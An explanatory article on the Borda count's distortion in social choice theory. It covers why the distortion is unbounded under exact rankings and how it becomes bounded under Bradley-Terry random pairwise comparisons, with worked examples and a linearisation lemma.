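# The Borda count's distortion: unbounded from rankings, bounded under random comparisons

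## The Borda count, average utility and distortion

The Borda count is a voting rule for choosing one option from several. Each voter ranks all the options, each place in a ranking carries a fixed number of points, and the option with the most points wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799), a French mathematician and naval officer who proposed it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770 and published it in 1784. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has mostly judged voting rules by whether they satisfy axioms, such as respecting majorities. Another approach assumes that each option has a numerical value, or utility, for each voter, and compares the winner's average utility with the highest average of any option.

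Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced this comparison in 2006 and called it distortion (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, 2021). The Borda count's distortion measures how much average utility voters can lose, in the worst case, when its winner is chosen. This loss has no limit when voters report exact rankings, but it is bounded when their comparisons are partly random.

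### Rank points and pairwise wins

With m alternatives (many papers call them candidates), the Borda count gives a voter's first choice m − 1 points, the second choice m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. Borda's own version gave one more point for each place, from m down to 1. This adds one point per voter to every total, so it doesn't change which alternative wins.

The points fall by the same amount at every step, even though a voter may like two alternatives almost equally and detest the next one down. Borda defended the equal steps in *On elections by ballot*. If a voter ranks A first, B second and C third, the ballot shows that the voter places B's merit somewhere between A's and C's, but it gives no reason to put B closer to either one, so Borda counted the two gaps as equal. He also argued that a given place must be worth the same on every ballot because the voters are equals.

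Borda points can also be counted from pairwise comparisons. For every pair of alternatives, each voter gives one win to the alternative he or she prefers. The total number of wins for an alternative x equals its Borda points, because on a ballot that ranks x in place r, x earns m − r points and has one win over each of the m − r alternatives below it. Summing over the ballots gives the result. Borda stated this equality for any number of alternatives but proved it only for three. Nanson gave the general argument in *Methods of election*, a paper read in 1882, under the heading *Cases of More than Three Candidates*.

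Recent work uses the pairwise form because it also applies when people compare two alternatives at a time without writing out a full ranking. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, define an alternative's Borda score as the sum, over all its opponents, of the share of voters who rank it above that opponent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a normalised version, the fraction of an alternative's comparisons that it wins. With n voters and every opponent counting equally, this fraction is the alternative's rank points divided by n(m − 1), so both versions put the alternatives in the same order.

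### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both forms of the count with an example in which five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

| Alternative | Points from the two voters | Points from the three voters | Total points | Pairwise wins |
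|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 7 | 2 over blue + 5 over green = 7 |
| Blue | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 3 over red + 3 over green = 6 |
| Green | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 | 0 over red + 2 over blue = 2 |

Red wins with 7 of a possible 10 points. Yet three of the five voters rank blue first, so blue beats both red and green in head-to-head majority votes. An alternative that beats every other one this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival. Green loses to blue by 3 to 2 and to red by 5 to 0, which makes it the Condorcet loser, the alternative that every other one beats.

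Red overtakes blue because green is on the ballot. Without green, blue would win by 3 to 2. With green, red gets five wins over it and blue only three, and those two extra wins outweigh blue's lead of one in the direct contest. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the outcome as a defect, since a majority has a clear favourite and does not get it. Borda's defenders would answer that the size of a victory matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the same dispute, in which Condorcet counted how many contests an alternative wins and Borda looked at the margins, and treats it as unresolved.

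The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser. Each ballot distributes m(m − 1)/2 points, so the average total per alternative is n(m − 1)/2, which is 5 in the colour example. An alternative that loses all its majority contests gets fewer than n/2 votes in each, so it finishes below the average, as Nanson showed, and cannot win. By the same argument, a Condorcet winner always finishes above the average, as blue does with 6, but another alternative may score higher.

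Plurality, the rule under which each voter names one favourite and the alternative named most often wins, has no such protection. Borda illustrated his complaint against it with an election in which 21 voters give A 8 first places, B 7 and C 6. Plurality elects A, although the other 13 voters put A last. On the ballots he wrote out, the pairwise wins are 16 for A, 21 for B and 26 for C, the reverse of the plurality order.

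A Condorcet winner need not exist. If one voter ranks red over blue over green, another ranks green over red over blue, and a third ranks blue over green over red, then majorities prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. The Borda count gives each colour 3 points, so a tie-break must decide the winner.

### Average utility

Whether red is a bad choice for the five voters depends on something their ballots do not contain, namely how much they care. To discuss this one needs cardinal utilities, numbers whose sizes and differences carry meaning. Write u_i(x) for the utility that voter i gets from alternative x. The average utility of x, also known as utilitarian welfare, is then

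U(x) = (u_1(x) + u_2(x) + … + u_n(x)) / n.

Where the voters are a sample from a large population, U(x) is the mean over that population. Many papers use the sum instead of the average, which gives the same order of alternatives and the same ratios between them, since the division by n cancels. Elections rarely collect voters' utilities. Anshelevich and colleagues give a mainly cognitive reason, which is that people can compare and rank options far more easily than they can put a number on each.

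Suppose first that all five voters have utility 1 for their favourite colour, 0.5 for their second and 0 for their third. The average utilities are 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green, the same as the colours' shares of pairwise wins. They match because Borda points are utilities up to a change of scale when every voter's utilities fall in equal steps and the steps are the same size for all voters. Under these conditions, the Borda winner has the highest average utility. Borda's argument for equal gaps is in effect a guess about utilities, though he spoke of merit.

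The same ballots could also come from voters with different utilities. The two voters who put red first might hardly care about the matter, with utilities of 0.2 for red, 0.1 for green and 0 for blue. The other three might care a great deal about blue, with utilities of 1 for blue, 0.1 for red and 0 for green. Red's average is then (2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1)/5 = 0.14 and blue's is 3/5 = 0.6. The Borda count still elects red because the rankings haven't changed, but this time the majority's favourite, blue, would have served the voters much better.

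Other utilities can reverse this result. If the two red-first voters return to 1, 0.5 and 0, while the three others value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, red averages 0.94 and blue 0.6, so majority rule would choose the option with the lower average. Average utility therefore doesn't consistently favour either Borda or Condorcet, and a rule that satisfies an attractive axiom may still do badly on average utility.

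### Distortion

Since the rule cannot see the utilities, one can ask how bad its choice might be across all the utilities that the voters could have. Let f be a voting rule and f(R) the alternative it selects when the voters submit the collection of rankings R. Its distortion is

distortion(f) = sup [ max over x of U(x) ] / U(f(R)),

where sup, the supremum, is the least number that no case exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number. The cases run over every collection of voters and every assignment of permitted utilities, with the rankings R following from the utilities. For a rule that draws its winner at random, U(f(R)) becomes the expected average utility of the winner. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 4 guarantees that the voters always get at least a quarter of the best available average utility, whatever their utilities happen to be.

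Anshelevich and colleagues illustrate the loss with two alternatives, a and b. Half the voters prefer a and half prefer b. The rankings are perfectly balanced, so a rule that must name one winner has nothing to go on; say that it names a. It may be that the voters who ranked a first are practically indifferent, with utility 1/2 for each alternative, while those who ranked b first have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Then

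U(a) = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼ and U(b) = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

The ratio is 3, so the voters receive a third of the utility that b would have given them. If the rule had chosen b, swapping the roles of the two groups would produce the same loss. The loss occurs because the rule never receives the information that would distinguish the two alternatives.

Distortion is a worst-case measure, so it does not show how often such losses happen. The ratio is 1 in any election where the Borda winner is also the best alternative, and a rule with a large distortion might still do well in most real elections. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, it needs no assumption about which utilities are likely.

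### Where zero lies, and how large a utility may be

Comparing alternatives by the ratio of their average utilities requires conditions that ranking them by average utility does not. One is that utilities must be non-negative. If the selected alternative had an average of −0.1 and the best one 0.5, the ratio would be −5, which is not a meaningful measure of loss.

The ratio also depends on which level of utility counts as zero. In the two-alternative example, adding 1 to every voter's utilities changes neither their preferences nor the strength of those preferences, and b still leads a by half a unit on average. But the ratio falls from ¾ ÷ ¼ = 3 to 1¾ ÷ 1¼ = 1.4. If we instead subtract ¼ from the original utilities, a's average is exactly zero and the ratio has no finite value. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio, because the factor cancels. We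 can therefore say that a rule secures a third of the attainable welfare only if we have fixed a point at which welfare is zero.

Choices between alternatives cannot determine the zero point of a person's utilities. Gölz and colleagues note that, under the standard model of random comparisons, even many comparisons by one person would recover that person's utilities only up to an additive shift. The analyst sets the zero by adopting a convention about which utilities to allow, and the literature on Borda's distortion uses two such conventions.

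Under the unit-sum convention, each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 across the m alternatives. With four alternatives, a voter who is indifferent among them must value each at ¼, while another voter may assign the whole 1 to a single alternative. Under the bounded convention, each utility lies between 0 and 1 with no condition on the total, so the indifferent voter may value all four alternatives at 0.9, or at 0.01.

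The choice between unit-sum and bounded utilities affects the size of the losses. In the two-alternative example, the ratio cannot exceed 3 with unit-sum utilities. Each voter who ranks a first must give it at least ½, so U(a) is at least ¼ and U(b), which equals 1 − U(a), is at most ¾. With bounded utilities, the voters who rank a first can value both alternatives at 0.1. Then U(a) is 0.05 and U(b) is 0.55, so the same ballots give a ratio of 11.

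Some papers also use a unit-range convention, in which each voter's least-liked alternative has utility 0 and their favourite has utility 1. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) describes this convention as incomparable with unit-sum, meaning that neither implies the other. Both are stricter than the bounded convention, as Gölz and colleagues point out. Non-negative utilities that add up to 1 cannot exceed 1, so every unit-sum case is also a bounded case. An upper limit on distortion for all bounded utilities therefore also holds for unit-sum utilities, as Alipour and Goyal observe of their own results. An example of heavy loss with unit-sum utilities is likewise valid under both conventions. An example with bounded utilities whose totals differ from 1 shows nothing by itself about the unit-sum case.

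## Why rankings alone leave Borda's distortion unbounded

With only three voters and four alternatives, the Borda count can choose an alternative that provides almost none of the attainable welfare. The ballots below are a hypothetical example.

| | First (3 points) | Second (2 points) | Third (1 point) | Last (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c | d |
| Voter 2 | c | b | d | a |
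| Voter 3 | d | b | a | c |

Alternative b is second on every ballot and gets 6 points. Each of the others has one first place, one third place and one last place, for 4 points. So b wins outright.

Suppose that every voter has utility 1 − 3ε for the alternative ranked first, 2ε for the next, ε for the third and 0 for the last, where ε is a small positive number. These utilities fit the rankings whenever ε is below 1/5. They also add up to 1, so the example is valid under both the unit-sum and the bounded convention. Summed over the three voters, the utilities are

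b: 2ε + 2ε + 2ε = 6ε

a: (1 − 3ε) + 0 + ε = 1 − 2ε,

and c and d also total 1 − 2ε. The best alternative is therefore (1 − 2ε)/(6ε) times as good as the winner. The ratio is about 16 at ε = 0.01 and about 166 at ε = 0.001, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks, although the ballots never change. Copying the three voters gives the same ratio in a larger electorate, and adding worthless alternatives at the bottom of every ballot gives it for any m above four.

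The loss arises because a second place earns 2 points whether the voter likes that alternative almost as much as the favourite or hardly at all. If the same three voters had utilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.01 and 0 in rank order, b would total 1.47 and each of the others 0.51, so b would be the best choice. In the ε example, Borda's assumption of equal steps between ranks is wrong in the same direction on all three ballots, so the errors add up.

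Majority voting doesn't help, because b beats each of a, c and d by two votes to one, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Every rule that elects a Condorcet winner when there is one therefore fails on this profile as Borda does. One such rule is Copeland's, which elects the alternative that wins the most majority contests. Alipour and Goyal list it with Borda as having unbounded distortion under unit-sum utilities.

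Any rule risks some loss on these ballots, but the loss is unbounded only if the rule elects b. Suppose it elects a instead. Voter 1 ranks a first, and with unit-sum utilities a voter's favourite among four alternatives is worth at least ¼, so a's total is at least ¼. In the worst case, d gets the most utility the rankings allow, which is 1 from voter 3, ⅓ from voter 2 and ¼ from voter 1. The ratio of d's total to a's is then 19/3, or about 6.3. By the symmetry of the profile, the same bound holds if the rule elects c or d.

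### The original result and its assumptions

The survey by Anshelevich and colleagues credits Procaccia and Rosenschein's 2006 paper with discovering that Borda's distortion is unbounded. According to *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010), the 2006 paper assumes that every voter truthfully and exactly ranks the alternatives from highest to lowest utility, and that the alternative with the lowest welfare wins any tie for first place.

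That treatment of ties allows smaller examples. If one voter ranks a over b over c and another ranks c over b over a, all three alternatives have 2 points. The tie goes to b, which both voters may value at almost nothing. In the four-alternative profile, b wins by two points, so tie-breaking does not affect the result.

With three alternatives and no ties, the loss can be unbounded only if the number of voters can grow. An alternative that nobody ranks first gets at most one point per voter, which is the average score, so an outright winner needs at least one first-place vote, and one is enough. Suppose 100 voters rank a over b over c, 100 rank c over b over a, and one ranks b over a over c. Then b wins with 202 points to a's 201 and c's 200. If the single voter values all three equally and every other voter values only their favourite, b's total utility is ⅓ and a's is 100⅓, a ratio of 301.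 Doubling the two large groups roughly doubles the ratio. Alipour and Goyal state the general result in a form that covers this case, namely that no finite function of m bounds Borda's distortion over all numbers of voters.

Caragiannis and Procaccia report that Procaccia and Rosenschein then restricted the utilities much further by assuming a specific structure for them, and called the resulting measure misrepresentation. Under this measure, most prominent rules have a distortion that grows in proportion to m, and Plurality's is m − 1. Distortion is therefore unbounded only when voters' utilities can fall steeply in one place and gently in another.

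### Why Plurality does better with unit-sum utilities

Under the unit-sum convention, Plurality's distortion is at most m². The proof takes two steps.

1. The winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its average utility is at least (1/m) × (1/m) = 1/m².
2. No alternative can have an average utility above 1, so the ratio is at most m².

When there are fewer voters than alternatives, a similar argument gives a tighter upper limit. The winner has at least one first place, so its total is at least 1/m. No total exceeds n, so the ratio is at most nm. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* combines the two cases and gives Plurality's distortion as Θ(min(n, m) · m). Θ means that the value lies between two constant multiples of the expression; O states only the upper limit and Ω only the lower one.

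No deterministic rule, meaning one that always names a definite winner, can guarantee a distortion below the order of m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the reason with an election in which m − 2 alternatives are each the favourite of an equal share of the voters. The two remaining alternatives, y and z, are each ranked second by half the electorate, and voters with the same favourite agree on which of the two comes second. A rule that elects y or z may choose an alternative that is worth nothing to anyone, since all the voters might value only their favourites. Suppose instead that the rule elects some favourite x, whose supporters rank y second. Those supporters may value all m alternatives equally, and the other voters may not value x at all, which gives x an average value of 1/(m(m − 2)). The half of the electorate that ranks z second may value z as highly as their favourites, at ½,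 which gives z an average of at least ¼. The ratio is then at least m(m − 2)/4. With ten alternatives, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 20, and Plurality's is at most 100.

Plurality has bounded distortion and Borda does not because, under the unit-sum convention, only a first place has a guaranteed value. It is worth at least 1/m, while any lower place may be worth nothing. A deterministic rule therefore has bounded distortion, for a given m, exactly when the winner's share of first places has a positive lower bound. If the share is always at least s, the winner's average value is at least s/m and the distortion is at most m/s. If the share can be arbitrarily small, the winner's few supporters may be indifferent while everyone else values only their favourite, and the distortion has no limit. A plurality winner always has a share of at least 1/m, but a Borda winner may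 have no first places, like b in the four-alternative profile.

Caragiannis and Procaccia proved that Plurality has distortion Ω(m²) under any fixed instruction for turning a voter's utilities into a single vote, including "name your favourite". The distortion is far lower if each voter instead chooses a vote at random, naming each alternative with a probability equal to its utility. Under the unit-sum convention these probabilities add up to 1, and an alternative's expected share of the votes equals its average utility. In a large electorate with the utilities of the four-alternative profile at ε = 0.01, b would get about 2% of the votes and a, c and d nearly 33% each. The distortion stays below a constant once the number of voters is of the order of m ln m, and it approaches 1 as the electorate grows further.

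### Drawing the winner by lot

The voting rule itself can also be random. In the evenly split election between two alternatives that gave a ratio of 3, choosing the winner by coin toss gives an expected average utility of (¼ + ¾)/2 = ½, so the ratio falls to 3/2. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that 3/2 is the best worst-case ratio for two alternatives with unit-sum utilities.

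For larger m, Boutilier and colleagues proved that randomised rules cannot do better than Ω(√m), as the survey by Anshelevich and colleagues reports. One way to see this is to take an election in which √m alternatives are each the favourite of an equal share of the voters. Whatever lottery a rule uses, at least one of these favourites, say x, wins with probability at most 1/√m. Let x's supporters value only x, and let all other voters have utility 1/m for every alternative. Then x's average utility is at least 1/√m, while the winner's expected average utility is at most 2/m, so the ratio is at least √m/2.

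This limit is close to what the best lotteries achieve. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* places their distortion between half and twice √m. With 100 alternatives, that is between 5 and 20, whereas a deterministic rule can have a distortion of 2,450 in the election that Anshelevich and colleagues describe. Boutilier and colleagues also found a simple lottery with near-optimal distortion, O(√m log m). Half the time it picks an alternative uniformly at random, and half the time it picks one with probability proportional to its score, where each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, ½ to their second, ⅓ to their third and so on.

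### Bounded utilities

Plurality's guarantee depends on the unit-sum convention. If utilities need only lie between 0 and 1, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion, even with two voters. Suppose one voter prefers a to b, the other prefers b to a, and the rule elects a. If the first voter values a at a tiny δ and b at 0, while the second values b at 1 and a at 0, then b's total utility is 1/δ times a's, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. If the rule elects b instead, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged. Adding alternatives that both voters rank last and value at 0 doesn't help, because electing one of them would be even worse.

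The argument works for Plurality as well as for Borda, because a first place no longer guarantees a utility of 1/m.

Drawing one of the m alternatives uniformly at random, without reading any ballots, still guarantees at least 1/m of the best average utility, because the best alternative wins with probability 1/m. When utilities are bounded, no rule based on exact rankings has a lower worst-case distortion. If m voters have m different favourites, some alternative wins with probability at most 1/m. The voter who ranks it first may value only that alternative, while the other voters have zero utility for everything, so the distortion is at least m.

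### A defect of Borda or of the test

Few people would accept that last conclusion as advice about elections, and critics of distortion object similarly to how well it rates Plurality. Alipour and Goyal point out that Plurality discards most of the information in the rankings and suffers from the spoiler effect, in which an extra candidate draws votes from a similar one and changes the winner. In Borda's election with 21 voters, for example, B and C split the 13 votes against A. Yet under the classic measure, Plurality has the best possible order of distortion among deterministic rules, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland is unbounded. Alipour and Goyal believe such counterintuitive findings have limited the framework's influence on the design of practical voting systems.

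Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), including Procaccia himself, make a related criticism in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, calling the classic notion "arguably too conservative". They object that useful guarantees require restrictive assumptions about utilities, so the analysis may not help anyone find an appealing rule, and they propose averaging over randomly drawn utilities instead. They also consider a policy maker who has to defend a voting rule in public. Once the ballots are known, a newspaper could report that the winner was probably a poor choice given those ballots. Nobody could report the loss measured by the voters' actual utilities, because these never become public. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore regard a guarantee about actual utilities as more than the policy maker needs. It may be more than the policy maker needs to protect their reputation,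 but the voters bear the loss even if nobody can document it.

Plurality's advantage depends largely on the unit-sum convention, under which only a first place guarantees an alternative any positive value. In effect, a rule with bounded distortion can never elect an alternative that everyone ranks second, however good a compromise it may be. Plurality's advantage disappears under other assumptions. With bounded utilities, no deterministic rule has a finite guarantee. In the setting known as metric distortion, where voters rank alternatives by their distance in a shared space, *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* shows that Plurality and Borda tie at 2m − 1 and Copeland achieves 5.

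A further example needs no condition on the sum of the utilities. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) supposes that voters give some weight to the common good when they rank. Each voter orders the alternatives by (1 − γ) times their own utility plus γ times the average utility of the electorate, with γ above zero. If a voter ranks the winner w above some x, then

(1 − γ)u_i(w) + γU(w) ≥ (1 − γ)u_i(x) + γU(x) ≥ γU(x).

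Under both Plurality and Borda, at least a share 1/m of the voters rank the winner above any given rival. Adding up the inequality over those voters gives

U(x)/U(w) ≤ m(1 − γ)/γ + 1.

With four alternatives and γ = ½, the upper bound on distortion is 5 for either rule. The bound grows to infinity as γ approaches zero, where voters consider only themselves and the four-alternative profile applies again. These bounds show that Borda's unbounded distortion comes from combining the rule with a particular assumption about how people fill in their ballots. Because they are only upper bounds, they don't prove that the two rules perform equally well.

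Defenders of the worst-case measure can accept all this and still argue that it is needed. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* observes that judging rules by axioms seems necessary when there is no concrete measure of an alternative's quality. But when people have utilities and the aim is to give them as much utility as possible, an axiom such as electing the Condorcet winner does not stop a rule from choosing b. If the designer has no evidence about how utilities are distributed, an average over an assumed distribution is only as reliable as the assumption.

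Caragiannis and Procaccia describe a case that fits this defence well. Several rovers with poor radio links are scanning an area on Mars and must choose a joint plan from a million options. Each rover has already computed a utility for every plan, on a scale of one to a million, but sending all those numbers would take about 20 million bits, while a single vote takes only 20. Because the utilities exist and the designers care about their sum, it would clearly be a failure to choose a plan that every rover ranks second but that has almost no utility for any of them.

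Distortion is harder to justify as a measure in a public election, where the zero point of utility and the total allotted to each voter are conventions. Plurality's lead over Borda depends on one of these conventions. The proof that Borda's distortion is unbounded holds under either convention, but it requires ballots that report preferences without error. In the ε example, voter 1 prefers b to c by only ε but always ranks b above c. If voters sometimes reversed candidates they valued almost equally, b would lose much of its lead.

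## What random pairwise comparisons reveal about strength of preference

People who compare two options of almost equal value often answer differently on another occasion, but they rarely reverse a strong preference. The frequency of reversals in a population therefore gives information about strength of preference that exact rankings lack. Using it requires an assumption about how utilities turn into choices, and the work on Borda's distortion under random comparisons mostly assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

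### One person's comparisons

In the Bradley-Terry model, a person with utilities u prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals ½ at t = 0. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, determines how strongly differences in utility affect choices. The odds of choosing x over y are e^(β(u(x) − u(y))) to 1, so adding a constant to all of a person's utilities doesn't change the odds.

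*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) traces the Bradley-Terry model to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952 and by Luce in 1959, and notes that real choices can violate it. A person may usually prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, for instance because each pair draws attention to different features. The model rules this out because it orders all three alternatives on a single utility scale.

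The size of β is meaningful only once the utility scale is fixed. With utilities between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 1, and a person facing it picks the worse alternative with probability 1/(1 + e^β). Gölz and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that this happens 1% of the time. The odds of choosing the better alternative are then 99 to 1, so β = ln 99, or about 4.6. At this value, a person chooses the better alternative about 91% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.5, 61% when they differ by 0.1 and 51% when they differ by 0.01. An error rate of 10% would give a β of about 2.2, and 0.1% would give about 6.9.

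The model also uses the same β for everyone. Someone with β = 10 and a utility difference of 0.1 makes the better choice 73% of the time, and so does someone with β = 5 and a difference of 0.2. If some people answer more carefully than others, their care looks like a stronger preference in the data. Random comparisons therefore reveal strength of preference only to the extent that people with equal utility differences are equally consistent.

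### Random rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea from pairs to full rankings. Each alternative x has a strength e^(βu(x)). The voter picks the first-place alternative with probabilities proportional to these strengths, then picks the second in the same way from those left, and so on until all are ranked.

Suppose a voter values a at 1 and b, c and d at 0, with β = ln 99. The strengths are 99, 1, 1 and 1, so a comes first with probability 99/102, or about 97%. Every order of the other three is equally likely, so their expected Borda points are equal.

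This model gives the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley-Terry. When the voter first picks either x or y, the odds of picking x rather than y are e^(βu(x)) to e^(βu(y)), regardless of which other alternatives remain. The voter therefore ranks x above y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

Alipour and Goyal describe an equivalent process in which each voter perceives every utility with some error and ranks the alternatives by the perceived values. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Its scale is 1/β, so a larger β means smaller errors. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, which again gives the Bradley-Terry probability for each pair.

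Alipour and Goyal show that in a large electorate, it makes little difference whether welfare is measured by underlying or perceived utilities. Welfare should depend on perceived utilities if the "errors" are real changes in a voter's liking for an alternative from day to day. If the errors have mean zero, they cancel in the average, so each alternative's average perceived utility approaches its average underlying utility. The ratio of two alternatives' average perceived utilities then approaches the ratio of their average underlying utilities, provided that the denominator stays away from zero.

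### From one person to a population

The win rate p(x≻y) is the probability that a random member of the population prefers x to y in one comparison. It is the average of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) over everyone's utilities. To score an alternative against all the others, one also needs to know how often each opponent appears. Let μ be the sampling distribution, from which the two members of each comparison pair are independent draws. The expected Borda score of x is

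BC(x) = Σ μ(y) p(x≻y),

where the sum runs over all alternatives y. It includes x itself, with p(x≻x) = ½, because independent draws may produce the same alternative twice. If μ gives every alternative the same weight, these scores put the alternatives in the same order as their expected rank points on Plackett-Luce ballots.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the observed share of comparisons an alternative x wins converges to BC(x) as the number of people, n, grows. For a fixed set of alternatives, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, with a larger constant when some alternatives rarely appear. The result doesn't depend on how one person's answers relate to each other, so they may come from a single consistent ranking or from independent choices that sometimes form a cycle.

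If each person were identified and compared every pair many times, the aggregation problem would disappear. Each person's utilities would still be known only up to an additive shift, but that shift changes every alternative's average utility by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one is best. In the setting of Gölz and colleagues, however, the comparisons are anonymous and a person may supply only one, so the Borda count uses only choice probabilities averaged over people who may disagree.

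### If choice probabilities were linear

These averages would be enough if the probability of choosing x rose in a straight line with the utility difference. Suppose that each person preferred x to y with probability ½ + c(u(x) − u(y)), for some constant c between 0 and ½. The limit of ½ keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Averaging over the population gives

p(x≻y) = ½ + c(U(x) − U(y)),

and averaging again over opponents gives

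BC(x) = ½ + c(U(x) − U(μ)),

where U(μ) = Σ μ(y)U(y) is the average utility of an alternative drawn from μ. Every alternative has the same U(μ), so the Borda score is a constant plus a multiple of average utility. The Borda winner is then the best alternative, with a distortion of 1, however much people disagree and whatever μ is.

Each person's influence on a win rate would be proportional to how strongly they prefer one alternative to the other. Someone with a utility difference of 0.01 chooses almost at random, so many such people give the two alternatives nearly equal numbers of wins. Someone with a difference of 0.5 shifts the expected number of wins fifty times as much.

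Caragiannis and Procaccia use the same principle when they have voters choose at random, with probabilities equal to their utilities. Gölz and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration and note that the principle would carry over to any observed choice whose probability is an affine function of the utilities (a linear function plus a constant). But Caragiannis and Procaccia could instruct their voters to randomise this way, whereas people comparing two options follow their own response curves, and the Bradley-Terry curve isn't a straight line.

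### When a curved response does no harm

A curved response does not mislead the Borda count if everyone has the same utilities. In that case

BC(x) = Σ μ(y) σ(β(u(x) − u(y))),

and every term with positive weight increases with u(x). An alternative with higher utility therefore has a higher Borda score, for any β and any μ. The logistic curve changes the gaps between scores but not their order.

The Borda order can also match the order of average utility when people's utilities differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies comparisons that depend on a hidden context, such as who is answering. The two orders match if the deviations of a random person's utilities from the average are independent across alternatives and have the same distribution for each, under a mild condition that excludes gaps in the distribution around zero. The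 win rate is then an increasing function F of U(x) − U(y), with the same F for every pair, so the argument for shared utilities applies with F in place of σ.

The four-alternative profile fails this condition badly. All three voters assign b the same utility, 2ε, while each rival has utility close to 1 for one voter and close to 0 for the other two.

More generally, let G_i(t) be the probability that person i chooses an alternative worth t to them over an opponent drawn from μ. Then BC(x) is the population average of G_i(u_i(x)), whereas U(x) is the average of u_i(x). Borda thus applies a curve to each utility before averaging. With a linear response, G_i is a straight line with the same slope for everyone. With shared utilities, everyone has the same curve and the same utility for each alternative. If people disagree and the response is curved, the two averages may rank the alternatives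 differently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this form for comparisons without noise, where G_i(t) is essentially the share of alternatives that person i values below t. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, G_i is S-shaped, so Borda gives very high and very low utilities less weight than averaging utilities would. They don't think this is always a fault, because a rule that follows the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

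### A minority that cares more

To illustrate the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that builds a chatbot to help students apply to college. The chatbot may or may not mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. At one point they suppose that 80% of the users come from high-income families. Those users would slightly prefer other content, while the remaining 20% benefit greatly from the information.

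Suppose the low-income students value an answer that mentions the grant at 1 and one that omits it at 0, while the others value the mention at 0 and the omission at δ. The average utility is then 0.2 for mentioning the grant and 0.8δ for omitting it, so mentioning it is better whenever δ is below 0.25.

If all students compare the two answers without error, mentioning the grant wins 20% of comparisons however small δ is. With Bradley-Terry choices and β = ln 99, it wins 55% when δ = 0.05, because the high-income students choose almost at random and the low-income students almost always choose the answer they prefer. At δ = 0.2 it wins only 43%, although its average utility is still higher, at 0.2 against 0.16. The Borda winner switches at δ ≈ 0.109, while the answer with the higher average utility switches only at δ = 0.25.

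The difference arises because the curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. For small gaps, the probability of choosing the better alternative rises at a rate of β/4, or about 1.15 per unit of utility. Over the full range from 0 to 1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.99, an average rate of 0.49. Weak preferences therefore have up to about 2.3 times (1.15/0.49) as much influence per unit of utility as strong ones. Random comparisons show that the low-income students care more, but understate how much more.

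### The linearisation lemma

Gölz and colleagues turn this observation into a bound that holds for every population. Define

L = σ′(0) = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

L is the logistic curve's slope at zero, and ℓ is its average slope from 0 to β. Their lemma states that for any two alternatives x and y with utilities between 0 and 1,

β(ℓU(x) − LU(y)) ≤ p(x≻y) − ½ ≤ β(LU(x) − ℓU(y)).

The win rate lies between two affine functions of the average utilities, even though each person's choice probability is nonlinear in their utilities. The proof starts with one person's scaled utility difference, z = β(u(x) − u(y)), which lies between −β and β.

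1. Suppose that u(x) ≥ u(y). The logistic curve is concave for positive z, so it lies below its tangent at zero, and σ(z) − ½ ≤ Lz = βL(u(x) − u(y)). Because ℓ ≤ L and u(y) ≥ 0, replacing Lu(y) by ℓu(y) can only increase the right-hand side. This gives σ(z) − ½ ≤ β(Lu(x) − ℓu(y)).
2. Suppose that u(x) < u(y). The curve is convex for negative z, so it lies below the straight line that joins its points at −β and 0. By symmetry that line has slope ℓ, so σ(z) − ½ ≤ ℓz = βℓ(u(x) − u(y)). Because u(x) ≥ 0, replacing ℓu(x) by Lu(x) can only increase the right-hand side, which gives the same bound.
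3. The same inequality therefore holds for everyone. Averaging it over the population replaces u(x) and u(y) by U(x) and U(y), which proves the upper bound.
4. Exchanging x and y and using p(x≻y) = 1 − p(y≻x) gives the lower bound.

Steps 1 and 2 both rely on utilities being nonnegative, so the choice of zero point affects the result. The upper limit of 1 also matters because it keeps z within β of zero. Without this limit, the average slope ℓ could be arbitrarily small.

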